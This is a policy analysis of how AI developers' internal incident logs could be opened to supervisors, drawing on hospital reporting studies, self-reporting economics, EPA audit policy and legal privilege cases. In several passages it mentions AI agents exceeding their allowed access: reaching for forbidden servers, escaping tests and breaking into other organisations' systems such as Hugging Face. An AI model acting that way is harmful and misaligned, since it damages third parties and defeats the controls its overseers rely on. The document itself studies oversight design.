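This is probably the clearest evidence for letting a supervisor read a firm's log instead of waiting for notices, but also that the log isn't enough. At an AI developer, the agents' transcripts would be the equivalent of the charts.

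### What people give as their reasons

In the 2012 study, HHS OIG asked hospital administrators why staff hadn't reported each event. Their answers, as shares of all 293 events, were mainly about recognition:

| Administrators' explanation | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| No perceptible error caused the event | 12% |
| Staff expected the outcome or side effect | 12% |
| The event did little harm, or staff had put it right | 11% |
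| The event wasn't on a mandatory reporting list | 9% |
| The event was common | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after discharge | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| No reason given for why staff didn't think it reportable | 2% |
| Staff usually report this type of event but didn't this time | 25% |

For the last group, administrators suspected that staff were short of time or that they assumed a colleague would report. The list doesn't include fear of blame, lawsuits or regulators.

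Fear may still have mattered. Managers may not know that their staff are afraid of them, and they have little reason to mention it to a federal auditor if they do. Frightened staff can also tell themselves that an event wasn't reportable. But if administrators classified events correctly, fear could have suppressed reports of only the 25% of events that staff knew how to recognise. Reporting all of those would have raised the capture rate to 38%, and most of the harm would still have gone unreported.

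*Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* used a survey to compare how often staff thought events were reported with their opinions on other aspects of their hospital, with between about 5,100 and 6,200 answers for each comparison. The perceived frequency of reporting correlated most strongly with feedback and communication about errors (0.378), followed by openness of communication (0.267) and management's support for safety (0.243). The correlations were weaker for a non-punitive response to errors (0.116) and for staffing (0.107), a rough stand-in for lack of time.

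People who hear what happened to the last report seem more likely to file another, or at least to believe that their colleagues do. The NRC tells its inspectors much the same about nuclear workers. But the survey findings are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire, and a weak correlation can mean that the questions measured fear badly. Edmondson's data suggest something similar. The statement that a mistake "is held against you" was less strongly related to error rates than the manager's coaching was, although it did separate the more fearful units from the others.

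None of this isolates the effect of fear of the regulator. The closest evidence concerns what hospitals tell the authorities, rather than what nurses tell hospitals. *Few adverse events reported to state systems* describes an earlier HHS OIG study in which the auditors concluded that hospitals were more likely to have failed to identify reportable events than to have withheld events they knew about. The 2025 memo complicates that conclusion, because hospitals had captured its ten unreported events, which included two deaths. Maxwell attributes much of the failure to confusion about the rules, and some hospitals couldn't establish whether they had sent a report at all. Hospitals could use confusion as an excuse, but the memo gives no sign that they were hiding these cases.

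On this evidence, fear of the regulator plausibly causes staff to stay silent, but the size of the effect is unknown and may be modest. The evidence comes from workplaces already used to outside inspection, so it can't settle what would happen when inspectors first arrive at an AI developer.

### Near misses that look like successes

People can learn from a near miss only if they recognize it as one, which supporters of near-miss reporting sometimes overlook. In the hospital study, administrators thought staff had ignored about one event in nine because it did little harm or somebody had corrected it, even though those patients had been harmed. An event that harms nobody is presumably even easier to dismiss.

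Staff can interpret a good outcome in different ways. If an agent tries to reach a forbidden server and fails, one engineer may conclude from the log entry that the controls work, while another reading the same entry notices that the rule that stopped the agent was only a day old. This ambiguity may explain why OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the evaluation behind the alert of 27 June 2026, even if nobody was afraid to speak.

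Even if they are promised immunity, staff won't report an event that nobody thinks is worth reporting. A reporting form could help a little by including questions about what stopped the event from becoming worse and whether that protection was deliberate or lucky.

### What this means for engineers at AI developers

Staff at AI developers may find it harder than hospital staff to recognize an event they should report. A nurse knows what a fall is, but an engineer who sees an agent leave notes in a software repository may be looking at something nobody has classified before. After its 2012 study, HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies publish a list of potentially reportable events to educate hospital staff. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators it interviewed had kept a list of events that staff must report. A similar list for AI would take little effort to produce, though it would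 need frequent revision, and staff should still report events that aren't on it.

Some engineers also have reasons to be cautious about reporting, if the OpenAI employees' account of pressure to keep quiet about the German wiki is right. The hospital survey suggests that people may also stop flagging cases if the senior staff who review them at OpenAI regularly reject them without explaining why.

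Whistleblower protections, such as the European Commission's confidential channel, help employees who already believe that something is seriously wrong and are prepared to go outside the company. Most entries in an incident log come from people who are not in that position. An engineer who reports that she skipped a check is admitting her own mistake, not exposing her employer's misconduct, and she needs to know how her manager will react. A confidentiality agreement may stop her from talking to a journalist, but it needn't stop her from writing in the company's own log.

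A supervisor could estimate how much staff leave out by borrowing the hospital auditors' method. It would draw a random sample of transcripts, have software look for triggers such as unexpected internet access, and ask experts to confirm the incidents. It would then check how many were already in the developer's log. If the experts found 50 incidents and seven of them were in the log, the capture rate would be 14%, with a margin of error from roughly 7% to 26%.

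Repeating the exercise before and after inspectors gained access would be even more informative. If the capture rate fell while the search method stayed the same, staff would probably have become less willing to report. The comparison would be weakest for events that leave no trace in a transcript, such as an engineer's private doubt about a test she approved.

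## Models and statistical studies of self-reporting under inspection

Letting inspectors read an AI developer's records could change three decisions at the firm: whether to look for failures, whether to record the ones staff find, and how candidly to write about them. Economists have modelled these decisions, mostly for polluters, and researchers have tested some of the ideas on American companies that reported their own environmental violations. The tests measure what companies told a regulator, which is a fourth decision. A company could report more to the government while its staff wrote less in its own files, and the data would show only the increase in reporting.

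### When admitting a violation costs less than hiding it

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider someone who has done something harmful and knows it. An authority examines people at random, and anyone it catches pays a penalty. The offender can instead admit the act beforehand, pay a smaller sum and avoid the examination. If she cares only about her average cost, she will admit it when

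cost of admitting ≤ chance of an examination × penalty

If someone who commits a harmful act has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $20,000, hiding it costs her $2,000 on average, so she will come forward if admitting it costs $2,000 or less. Charging exactly $2,000 for admitting it doesn't make the act more attractive, because she expects to pay the same either way.

Self-reporting saves the authority money. Suppose it oversees 1,000 firms, 300 of which have broken a rule, and examines a tenth of the firms that don't report themselves. It carries out 100 examinations if no firm comes forward and 70 if all 300 violators do. The saving is larger when the authority already knows about an event but not who caused it, because one admission ends the investigation. Hugging Face was in roughly this position in July 2026, between announcing that an AI agent had attacked it and learning that the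 agent was OpenAI's.

The discount for admitting a violation has to be large when detection is unlikely. In the example it is 90%, but it would be only 40% if the chance of detection were 60%. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small. They also suggested that some people don't report because they underestimate the chance of detection, know that their own offence is unusually hard to detect, or don't realise they have committed one. A bigger discount wouldn't help with the last problem, which was the most common one in the hospital studies.

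### A worked example of the decision to record

A firm deciding whether to log a failure internally faces a similar comparison. It gains by recording the failure if the expected cost of doing so is less than the penalty for concealment multiplied by the chance that someone will discover the failure anyway. The numbers in the table are illustrative and in arbitrary units, with a concealment penalty of 20.

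| Situation | Expected cost of recording | Chance of discovery | Expected cost of concealing | Does the firm record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can't read the log | 1 | 10% | 2 | Yes |
| Inspectors can read it | 5 | 20% | 4 | No |
| Inspectors can read it, and the firm gets credit for recording | 1 | 20% | 4 | Yes |
| Inspectors can read it, there is no credit, and machine-made records are good | 5 | 60% | 12 | Yes |

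In the first row, recording costs the firm little more than staff time. Once inspectors can read the log, an entry might lead to a fine, so the expected cost of recording rises to 5. Inspectors also become more likely to discover a failure that the firm has hidden, but not by enough to offset the higher cost of recording. The firm stops recording, as opponents of access predict.

Giving firms credit for recording failures changes the result. The credit could be a safe harbour, which reduces or waives the penalty for a firm that promptly reports and corrects a failure. American nuclear plants get something similar for minor violations they enter in their own logs. The last row includes no credit, but agents' transcripts and network logs make discovery so likely that a firm would expect to do worse by hiding the failure than by recording it.

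With a recording cost of 5 and a penalty of 20, recording a failure is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 25%. Much of the dispute over access therefore depends on how often an inspector would discover an unrecorded failure. At an AI developer, this chance is probably high when an agent breaks into another company's systems and low when a researcher approves a test despite having doubts about it. Opening the log to inspectors could therefore lead to more entries about break-ins and fewer about researchers' doubts.

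The table also treats the firm as a single decision-maker. Credit for the company gives an engineer little reason to report an incident if she mainly fears her manager. She might still write an entry if good automatic records led her to expect that someone would find out.

### Vague entries

Staff can also record a failure and leave out the embarrassing part. Kaplow and Shavell extended their model to several harmful acts of differing seriousness, which means that someone guilty of a serious act could admit to a minor one. To prevent this, the authority has to check some of the minor admissions as well:

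saving from the lesser admission ≤ chance of a check × extra penalty for lying

Suppose a firm loses 5 units if it reports in full that staff switched off a safeguard, but only 1 if it vaguely reports a "configuration problem". If an inspector exposes the vague account, the firm loses another 19. The vague account avoids a loss of 4, so the inspector must check at least 4/19, or about 21%, of the entries that look minor to remove that advantage. An inspector who read only the entries marked "serious" would give staff a reason to mark failures "minor".

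This works only if a check can reveal the truth. A transcript may show that an agent had internet access it shouldn't have had, but if nobody wrote down why, the inspector has to rely on what the engineer chooses to say in an interview.

### Reporting too much

A supervisor could raise the penalty for concealment until almost any failure was worth recording. In the second row of the table, raising it from 20 to 26 would be enough. But heavy penalties can lead firms to report so much that the important cases are hard to find.

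A bank that must report suspected money laundering, and pays a large fine for missing a case, has reason to report any payment that looks slightly odd. If a report costs the bank $50 and the fine is $1 million, reporting makes sense whenever the chance of being fined for not reporting exceeds 1 in 20,000. The authorities then have to work out which reports matter.

Suppose an AI developer's monitors flag 10,000 odd events in a year, of which 20 are serious. If staff examine them and forward 200 reports that include 18 of the serious events, a supervisor that can read 500 reports will see all 18. If the developer instead forwards all 10,000 to be safe, and the supervisor reads a random 500, it will see one serious event on average.

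In Kaplow and Shavell's model, if an examination costs $1,000 and the chance of one is 10%, self-reporting saves money only when each report costs less than about $111 to process. They conclude that requiring reports may not be worthwhile for acts whose harm falls below some threshold. For AI developers, this is an argument for keeping minor near misses in a log that inspectors can search and reporting only serious events. Staff would still have to rank the entries by importance, so inspectors would need to check a sample of those ranked low.

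### Why a firm might prefer not to look

In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, offenders know what they have done, but large companies are often unaware of their own violations. During a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, Coors discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. It disclosed the results, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never otherwise have known about. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) use the case in *Environmental Self-Auditing* to explain why penalties based on a firm's own findings discourage it from looking.

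In the model, a firm decides whether to investigate and whether to fix what it finds. Investigating makes the regulator more likely to learn of a violation, because it leaves documents and more employees learn of the problem. In one example, the chance of detection is 30% if the firm has investigated and 15% if it hasn't.

Suppose a leak does $100,000 of damage and would cost $60,000 to repair. With a fine of about $333,000, a firm that knows about the leak expects to pay $100,000 if it does nothing, so it repairs the leak. But a firm that has never looked expects to pay only $50,000, which is less than the repair would cost, so it is better off not looking even if the investigation is free. Raising the fine would increase the expected cost of not looking, but it would also make firms that had investigated overspend on repairs and pay more for harms that aren't worth fixing.

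AI developers face a similar incentive. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching transcripts it had already stored, and nobody else was likely to find them there. If a supervisor had responded with a large fine, other developers would have had a reason not to search.

One of Pfaff and Sanchirico's solutions is to make the fine depend on how the regulator found the violation. In their example, revealing documents lead to 70% of detections at firms that have investigated and 20% at firms that haven't. The regulator charges eight times the harm if it detects the violation without such a document, and one and a third times the harm if it detects the violation through one. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums work only with one and a third.) Both kinds of firm then expect to pay fines equal to the harm, so investigating no longer raises a firm's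 expected fines. By the same logic, an AI supervisor would charge a developer far less for a break-in that an inspector found in the developer's own review than for one that a victim reported.

Another solution is an extra fine for harm that the firm would have repaired if it had looked for it. This seems well suited to AI developers, because a supervisor could penalise a developer for missing what a basic search of its transcripts would have found. The supervisor would have to define a basic search and update the definition as the tools improve.

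### What companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy, which reduces fines for companies that find and report their own violations. An EPA fine has one part that recovers what the company gained by breaking the rule and a "gravity" part that punishes the company. The EPA waives the whole gravity part if the company found the violation through systematic audits, and 75% of it otherwise. The company has to disclose the violation within 21 days (originally ten), correct it within 60 and take steps to prevent another. Repeated violations don't qualify, and neither do those that caused or may cause serious harm.

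The EPA said in 2000 that use of its Audit Policy had been "widespread", with about 670 organisations disclosing actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, with the violations the EPA found through ordinary enforcement in the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17.0% of those the EPA found.

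The fines support the same conclusion. Before any discount, the average fine was $5,674 for a self-disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's administrative cases and $527,236 in the civil courts. Self-disclosed violations usually drew lower fines even among violations of the same law.

Three of the 137 cases dominate the total, with 1,493 violations between them. One involved the telephone company GTE, which had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, two kinds of reporting failure still made up more than 70% of the self-disclosed cases. They also had to classify the self-disclosed violations themselves, and about half the ordinary cases had no recorded fine, but neither weakness seems likely to explain a gap this wide.

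The design of the discount might explain it. A company that reports a violation still pays back what it gained, so reporting makes sense only if the waived share of the fine exceeds the chance of going undetected, regardless of the fine's total size. The EPA waived $2.38 million of GTE's fine and kept $52,264, so the waived share was 98%, and reporting was the better choice even if the company had only a 3% chance of being caught. For a factory that saved $600,000 by not replacing its pollution equipment and faced another $400,000 as punishment, the waived share would be 40%, so it would gain by reporting only if the chance of detection were above 60%.

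Pfaff and Sanchirico offer other explanations. Missing paperwork may be cheaper to find than illegal emissions. A company that admits to emissions may also face lawsuits from private citizens, whereas one that admits to a reporting failure and corrects it generally doesn't. Some companies may have confessed to small violations to distract the EPA from large ones. Excluding violations that caused serious harm must also have kept out some of the worst cases. The data can't show which of these mattered most.

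Companies may also have found serious violations and corrected them without telling anyone. Such audits would have helped the environment but would not appear in the EPA's figures. The trivial disclosures to the EPA are therefore poor evidence that the companies' own files contained only trivial violations. An AI developer's internal log could likewise reveal much more than its reports to a supervisor.

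A supervisor could apply Pfaff and Sanchirico's comparison to AI developers' reports. If a developer voluntarily reported dozens of late forms and mislabelled tests while inspectors and victims kept finding break-ins, the number of reports should not reassure the supervisor.

### Whether inspections encourage disclosure

*Turning Themselves In*, Short and Toffel's study of the EPA's Audit Policy, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently had an inspection or an enforcement action, or if an EPA initiative had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more. *The consequences of environmental self-policing* (2007), which used data on hazardous waste, likewise found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose. These findings are evidence against the idea that inspection frightens companies into silence.

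This fits Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which a higher chance of detection makes admission more attractive. But inspectors tend to visit places where they expect trouble, and those places have more to disclose. Another study compared 551 companies that used the policy in the 1999 and 2000 fiscal years with 551 that the EPA had caught violating the law, and found no sign that inspections or enforcement led to more disclosure. The comparison group may have hidden an effect, since many of the companies in it had presumably been inspected too.

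Even if inspections encourage disclosure, they may not encourage candid internal notes, and none of these studies measured how candid such notes were. A factory manager who expects a visit has reason to disclose a missing permit before the inspector finds it, but also to stop colleagues from speculating in emails about what else might be wrong.

### What happened after companies disclosed

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether disclosure was a reliable sign that a facility would behave well afterwards. Among facilities covered by the US Clean Air Act, those that had disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less.

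Both effects were strong at facilities with clean records, but the researchers found no evidence of either at facilities with poor ones. The abstract of the published version, Toffel and Short (2011), reports better compliance and environmental performance among firms that disclosed, and concludes that they had earned the lighter enforcement. It doesn't mention whether the difference between clean and poor records held up, which would matter a great deal to a supervisor.

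The hazardous-waste study also found that facilities that disclosed were less likely to be inspected later, but in that study the benefit was smaller for facilities with good records. The two results conflict on which facilities benefit more. Different laws and regulators may explain part of the conflict, and facilities with good records may already have had few inspections, which would leave little room for a reduction.

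It is hard to tell whether self-policing caused the improvement. Managers who decide to disclose may already have decided to clean up, in which case the facility would have improved anyway. Fewer inspections also mean fewer chances to catch violations, so a facility's compliance record can improve even if its compliance does not. Pollution is a better measure than recorded violations, provided someone other than the facility checks it.

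An AI supervisor takes a risk if it rewards disclosure with fewer inspections before it knows which developers have earned them. A developer could then reduce scrutiny by disclosing a few minor incidents. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that Short's work on hundreds of facilities found that commitments to self-policing led to better compliance under certain conditions, and that monitoring companies worked better than warning them.

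### State laws that protected companies' audits

Cases like Coors's led many American states to go further than the EPA. Oregon passed the first law protecting company audits in 1993, and by August 2001 the EPA listed 26 states with some form of protection. An audit privilege prevents opponents in court from obtaining a company's confidential audit documents or using them as evidence. An immunity law spares a company the penalty for a violation it voluntarily reports and corrects. Twenty of the 26 states had both. The EPA objected to "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that offered them.

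Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003, when many of these laws came into force. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both toxic pollution and government inspections. Broader immunity raised both, which the researchers attribute to companies having less reason to prevent pollution. However, states didn't adopt these laws at random, and a state with a powerful chemical industry might differ from its neighbours in ways that also affect pollution.

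*Turning Themselves In* found some evidence that state immunity laws led to more disclosure, but none that privilege did. This is compatible with the finding that privilege reduced pollution, because a company that no longer fears its audit documents will be used against it may look harder for problems and fix more of them without telling the government. If so, a study of disclosures would miss most of the benefit.

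For AI developers, this modestly supports restricting how a supervisor can use what it reads in a log, but counts against broad immunity for whatever the log contains. The comparison is inexact because audit privilege kept documents out of court, whereas a use restriction would let an inspector read them. The state laws are therefore better evidence that companies look harder for problems when they have less to fear from their own records than that they would do so if an inspector could read those records.

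## Lawyer-led investigations and legal privilege

State audit laws gave companies special protection for their environmental reviews. No such law covers AI developers' incident reviews, but a developer can get some of the same protection by having its lawyers run the investigation. Two US legal rules then let it withhold much of what the lawyers and their experts produce from government agencies and people suing the company.

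### What the two rules protect

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the leading Supreme Court case on how the privilege applies to companies, a drug maker's chief lawyer had asked managers about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authority demanded their answers. The Court held that the answers were privileged because the managers had given them so that the company could get legal advice. But the privilege covered only what the managers had told the lawyers, so the tax authority could still question them about the payments itself.

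If an engineer tells her company's lawyer that she skipped a check, the lawyer's notes are privileged, but the fact that she skipped it isn't, so an inspector with the power to question her can ask about it. A company also can't make a network log privileged by sending it to a lawyer.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains that the privilege can extend to communications between lawyers and the outside consultants they hire to help them advise a client. This is why a company whose systems have been breached often has its law firm hire the technical investigators.

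Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege, since an opponent can sometimes obtain the factual parts by showing that it substantially needs them and can't reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. Lawyers' opinions and strategy are much harder to obtain. The protection doesn't cover documents that the company would have created anyway in the ordinary course of business, and most work-product disputes in data-breach cases have been about this limit.

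### Running two reviews of the same incident

Suppose an AI agent escapes a test and enters a hospital's computer system. The developer's engineers must stop the agent, find out how it got out and fix the weakness. The developer's lawyers must work out whether the hospital could sue, which laws the company may have broken and what it must tell the authorities. A careful developer runs these as separate reviews, with different people and separate contracts for any outside experts.

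The table shows what a supervisor could usually obtain under US law, assuming it has the power to demand documents.

| Record | Why it exists | Could the supervisor get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcripts and network logs | The systems produce them automatically | Yes |
| Engineer's report on the day | The company's normal procedure | Yes |
| Retrospective on the cause and repairs | To prevent a recurrence | Usually, even if a lawyer received a copy |
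| Experts' report for the law firm | To help the lawyers prepare for a lawsuit | Probably not, if the work really was separate |
| Lawyer's notes of an interview with the engineer | Legal advice | No, but the supervisor could interview her |
| Lawyer's memo on the company's liability | Legal advice | No |

If the ordinary review is thorough, a supervisor loses little by never seeing the lawyers' files. But the company might move the serious work to the lawyers and leave the engineers with a one-page summary. The supervisor would still be entitled to the raw logs, but it would have to repeat the investigation to learn what the company already knew.

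### Why Target won and Capital One lost

In four well-known US cases, companies tried to withhold investigations of data breaches from the people suing them. The rulings came from trial courts, so they don't bind other courts, but lawyers follow them closely.

| Case | Result | Facts that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | Largely protected | A separate ordinary investigation, and expert work to inform the lawyers' advice |
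| Capital One (2020) | Company had to produce the report | Same experts and same tasks as under an existing contract |
| Clark Hill (2021) | Company had to produce the report | No convincing separate investigation, and wide use of the report |
| Rutter's (2021) | Company had to produce the report | The experts' task was to find out whether a breach had happened |

After thieves stole customers' card data from the retailer Target in 2013, one team from Verizon investigated for the payment card companies and another worked for Target's lawyers. Target didn't claim privilege over the first team's investigation. The judge examined the disputed documents privately and let Target withhold most of them, but not emails in which its chief executive simply updated the board.

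Capital One also had outside lawyers and experts, but it had kept the security firm Mandiant on retainer for incidents since 2015. After confirming a breach in July 2019, the bank hired a law firm. Four days later, the bank, the law firm and Mandiant signed a new agreement, under which Mandiant would do the same kinds of work as before but report to the lawyers instead of the bank.

In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia asked whether a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant did the work, and whether Mandiant would have written much the same report without one. Nobody disputed that lawsuits were likely, but Capital One couldn't show that the report would have been different, because Mandiant's old and new contracts described the same services. The bank pointed to a short internal report as its ordinary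 review, but the court saw no evidence that Mandiant's report would have looked like that one if the lawyers hadn't been involved.

The source of payment and the report's wide circulation also counted against the bank. It first paid Mandiant from a retainer classed as a "business critical" expense, then from its cybersecurity budget, and later relabelled the cybersecurity payments as legal expenses. The report went to the bank's board, regulators, auditor and dozens of employees. Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2020) list this distribution among the reasons for the magistrate judge's order, which the district court upheld.

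A Chinese dissident sued his law firm, Clark Hill, after hackers stole and published his information. The firm said it had run two investigations and claimed privilege over one of them. But according to Alston & Bird (2021), the firm's understanding of the attack seemed to come solely from that one, and the court concluded that the firm had wanted cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice. Baker McKenzie's *Protecting Privilege Over Forensic Incident Reports in Data Breach Cases* (2021) adds that Clark Hill had shared the investigation's report with its IT staff and the FBI, which the court took as further evidence that the report was not a confidential communication with a lawyer.

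Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, had its lawyers hire investigators after a security alert. Under the investigators' contract, their purpose was to find out whether anyone had compromised sensitive data and, if so, how much. A company would want to know that whether or not anyone sued, and a court ordered Rutter's to produce the report.

These rulings help supervisors because a developer can't make an ordinary investigation privileged just by adding a law firm's name to the contract. But they also penalise a company for using what it learned, because the more engineers who read a report and act on it, the harder it becomes to argue that the report was for the lawyers.

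### Why lawyers discourage written reports

Companies can respond to these rulings by separating their reviews more carefully or by writing less. Schwarcz and colleagues found that writing less was common, based on 69 interviews they conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks.

All 23 lawyers in the study said they didn't always encourage a final written report on a breach, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to document every mistake. One lawyer said about three-quarters of his cases produced written reports before the Capital One ruling, and at most a quarter did afterwards.

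When lawyers did allow a report, they often shaped the wording. One asked for no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator remembered spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Some lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports. If the investigators listed nine repairs and the client made only three, a victim of the next attack could use the list against the client. That list would be among the most valuable pages for a supervisor, because it would show which warnings the company had received and ignored.

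Several lawyers were less likely to want a formal report if the client had very poor security or had responded badly, and more likely to want one if an attack had succeeded despite strong defences. A supervisor who read only the formal reports would therefore get too favourable an impression of the industry.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common these practices are across all companies or prove that privilege causes them. They contacted all ten law firms that appeared on more than two of 24 public lists of lawyers approved by cyber insurers, and reached lawyers at 70% of the firms with links to several major insurers. Firms that depend on insurers for work were especially likely to avoid reports. The researchers also interviewed lawyers at large firms outside the lists, but not companies' own general counsels, who might have described other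 priorities. Participants were uncomfortable being recorded, so one researcher took notes, and participants could comment on a summary of the findings.

The study examined companies that were victims of cyberattacks. An AI developer whose own agent broke into a hospital would probably face more serious legal claims than those companies, so its lawyers would have at least as much reason to discourage candid writing. But unlike many victims, the developer would probably have detailed transcripts of what its agent did.

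### Whether protection makes investigations better

Defenders of privilege argue that companies investigate more thoroughly if they can withhold the results from opponents in court. A lawyer needs the full story to give sound advice, and staff may hold back if their answers will soon appear in a lawsuit. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* warns that an unprotected forensic report can show plaintiffs which weaknesses to build their claims on. Jeff Kosseff argued more broadly in 2016, in work cited by Schwarcz and colleagues, that the rules of evidence discourage companies from paying for services that would prevent attacks.

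Meal, Visser and Cohen (2021), in *Privilege Lessons From Clark Hill Cybersecurity Doc Ruling*, stress that companies have compelling legal reasons to investigate and contain a breach. Technical findings can serve a legal purpose, because a lawyer can't decide whom the company must notify without knowing what the intruder took. An interviewee in NetDiligence (2021) argues that companies reluctant to hand over a report usually worry that doing so could waive privilege over the lawyers' other communications with the investigators, and aren't trying to hide the facts of the breach.

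The interviews give this defence some support, even though the researchers who conducted them criticise the present system. Lawyers reported writing less after courts made protection uncertain, as the defenders would predict. One lawyer said he would commission a full report when an attack had exposed no personal information, because outsiders were then unlikely to see the report and the client could use it a year later to check its repairs. But lawyers restricted reports even when they hoped for protection, so stronger privilege might not restore the missing detail. The closest statistical evidence is the link Guerrero and Innes found between state audit privileges and lower pollution. None of these studies compared the thoroughness of protected and unprotected incident reviews.

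Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the confidentiality of an incident review should not depend on whether lawyers run it, and that companies should have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. This division is sensible because engineers could discuss causes without routing everything through a law firm, and outsiders would still get the facts they need to hold the company responsible. The hard part would be deciding how much of the analysis companies must disclose.

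### Letting bank supervisors read privileged documents

If a company voluntarily gives a privileged document to one government agency, it loses the privilege against everyone else, according to most federal appeals courts that have considered the question. The Eighth Circuit accepted the opposite rule, known as selective waiver, in 1978. Under the majority rule, someone suing an AI developer could demand a privileged report that the developer had voluntarily shown to a supervisor. Lawyers in the interview study often refused to give regulators written material on a breach for this reason.

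Congress solved most of this problem for banks in 2006. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives information to a banking agency in the course of supervision keeps any privilege it had against other people. If an examiner reads a law firm's memo about a failed payment system, a customer suing the bank can't argue that the bank gave up its privilege by sharing the memo. The law doesn't stop the agency itself from using the memo.

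The statute doesn't settle whether an examiner can insist on seeing the memo. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has long said that its power to examine all of a bank's affairs covers privileged documents. Banks' lawyers reply that Congress must use clear language to override privilege, and that a rule about what happens after a document is handed over doesn't create a duty to hand it over. The dispute rarely reaches a court, because a bank that has to deal with its examiner for years has good reason to compromise.

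The Capital One case also suggests a gap in the protection. The bank gave Mandiant's report to its financial regulators, and the magistrate judge treated the report's regulatory significance as a sign that it had a business purpose. So even if showing a report to a supervisor doesn't waive its protection, a court might count the regulatory use as evidence that the report was never protected. Banks could argue that the statute forbids any effect on privilege, but a law for AI developers should address this question directly.

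No equivalent of the banking statute covers CAISSI or the California office that receives AI incident reports. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, also lacks one. Extending the statute to all three would be fairly easy and would remove one of a developer's better reasons for refusing to share records. It wouldn't help much if the developer fears the supervisor itself. Limits like those on NASA's pilot reports would matter more in that case.

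### Hospitals' protected safety reviews

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects hospitals' analysis without requiring a lawyer's involvement. A hospital collects reports and analysis in a special system and sends them to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that helps it learn from errors. Courts and most regulators generally can't obtain this material. The law also bars hospitals from punishing workers who report to the system in good faith, so it addresses workers' fear of their managers as well as the fear of lawsuits.

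The protection excludes original records, such as patients' charts and billing records, and information that the hospital keeps separately from the safety system. A nurse's analysis of why a patient received the wrong drug may be protected, but the chart entry showing which drug the patient received is not.

In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court considered whether the estate of a woman who died after spinal surgery could obtain a report that a surgical nurse had made through the hospital's patient safety system. Kentucky's regulations required hospitals to keep incident reports, and the court ruled that the hospital couldn't make that required information privileged by putting it in the protected system. It told the trial judge to review the report privately and separate out what was protected. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

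Hospitals feared that the ruling would let judges search their safety systems whenever a state required a report. The Kentucky court eased this concern in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), holding that a judge has no reason to look inside the protected system if the hospital has met its state reporting duties. This gives hospitals an incentive to file complete reports.

An AI law could do the same by requiring a factual account of each serious incident, with dates, affected systems, failed controls and repairs, and protecting a separate analysis in which staff speculate about causes. But a direct copy of the hospital law would also keep most of the analysis from the supervisor, so it would suit an industry body that shares lessons better than an inspector judging a particular firm. The banking statute lets a firm share protected material with its supervisor without having to disclose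 it to litigants.

### Narrower protection in Europe

Legal privilege covers fewer lawyers under EU competition law than under US law. In 2003 European Commission officials searched the British offices of Akcros Chemicals, part of the Akzo Nobel group, and copied emails between its general manager and the group's in-house competition lawyer. The companies claimed privilege. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010) the EU's highest court rejected the claim, ruling that an in-house lawyer isn't sufficiently independent of the company, even if he belongs to a national bar and follows its ethical rules.

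Under the court's earlier case law, the lawyer must also be entitled to practise in the European Economic Area, and the communication must concern the client's rights of defence. A memo written by a San Francisco developer's general counsel or by an American law firm could therefore be privileged in the United States but not in Brussels.

*Akzo Nobel* concerned competition investigations. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, so a court might well apply the same rule to its demands for documents under the AI Act, but this is untested. If the rule did apply, a developer would have to hire independent European lawyers for any analysis it wanted to protect from the office. The ruling may also make American developers reluctant to give documents to the Commission, because people suing them in the United States could argue that the disclosure had waived privilege there.

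### OpenAI and Anthropic under legal pressure

OpenAI has had strong reasons to expect lawsuits since the summer of 2026. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general had told the company by early August to keep everything related to the Hugging Face breach. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, California opened an investigation in September and then issued a subpoena, shortly after reports that the FTC was likely to escalate its probe of OpenAI and other developers. Ruberry's *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by 4 October. Any of them that suffered harm could sue.

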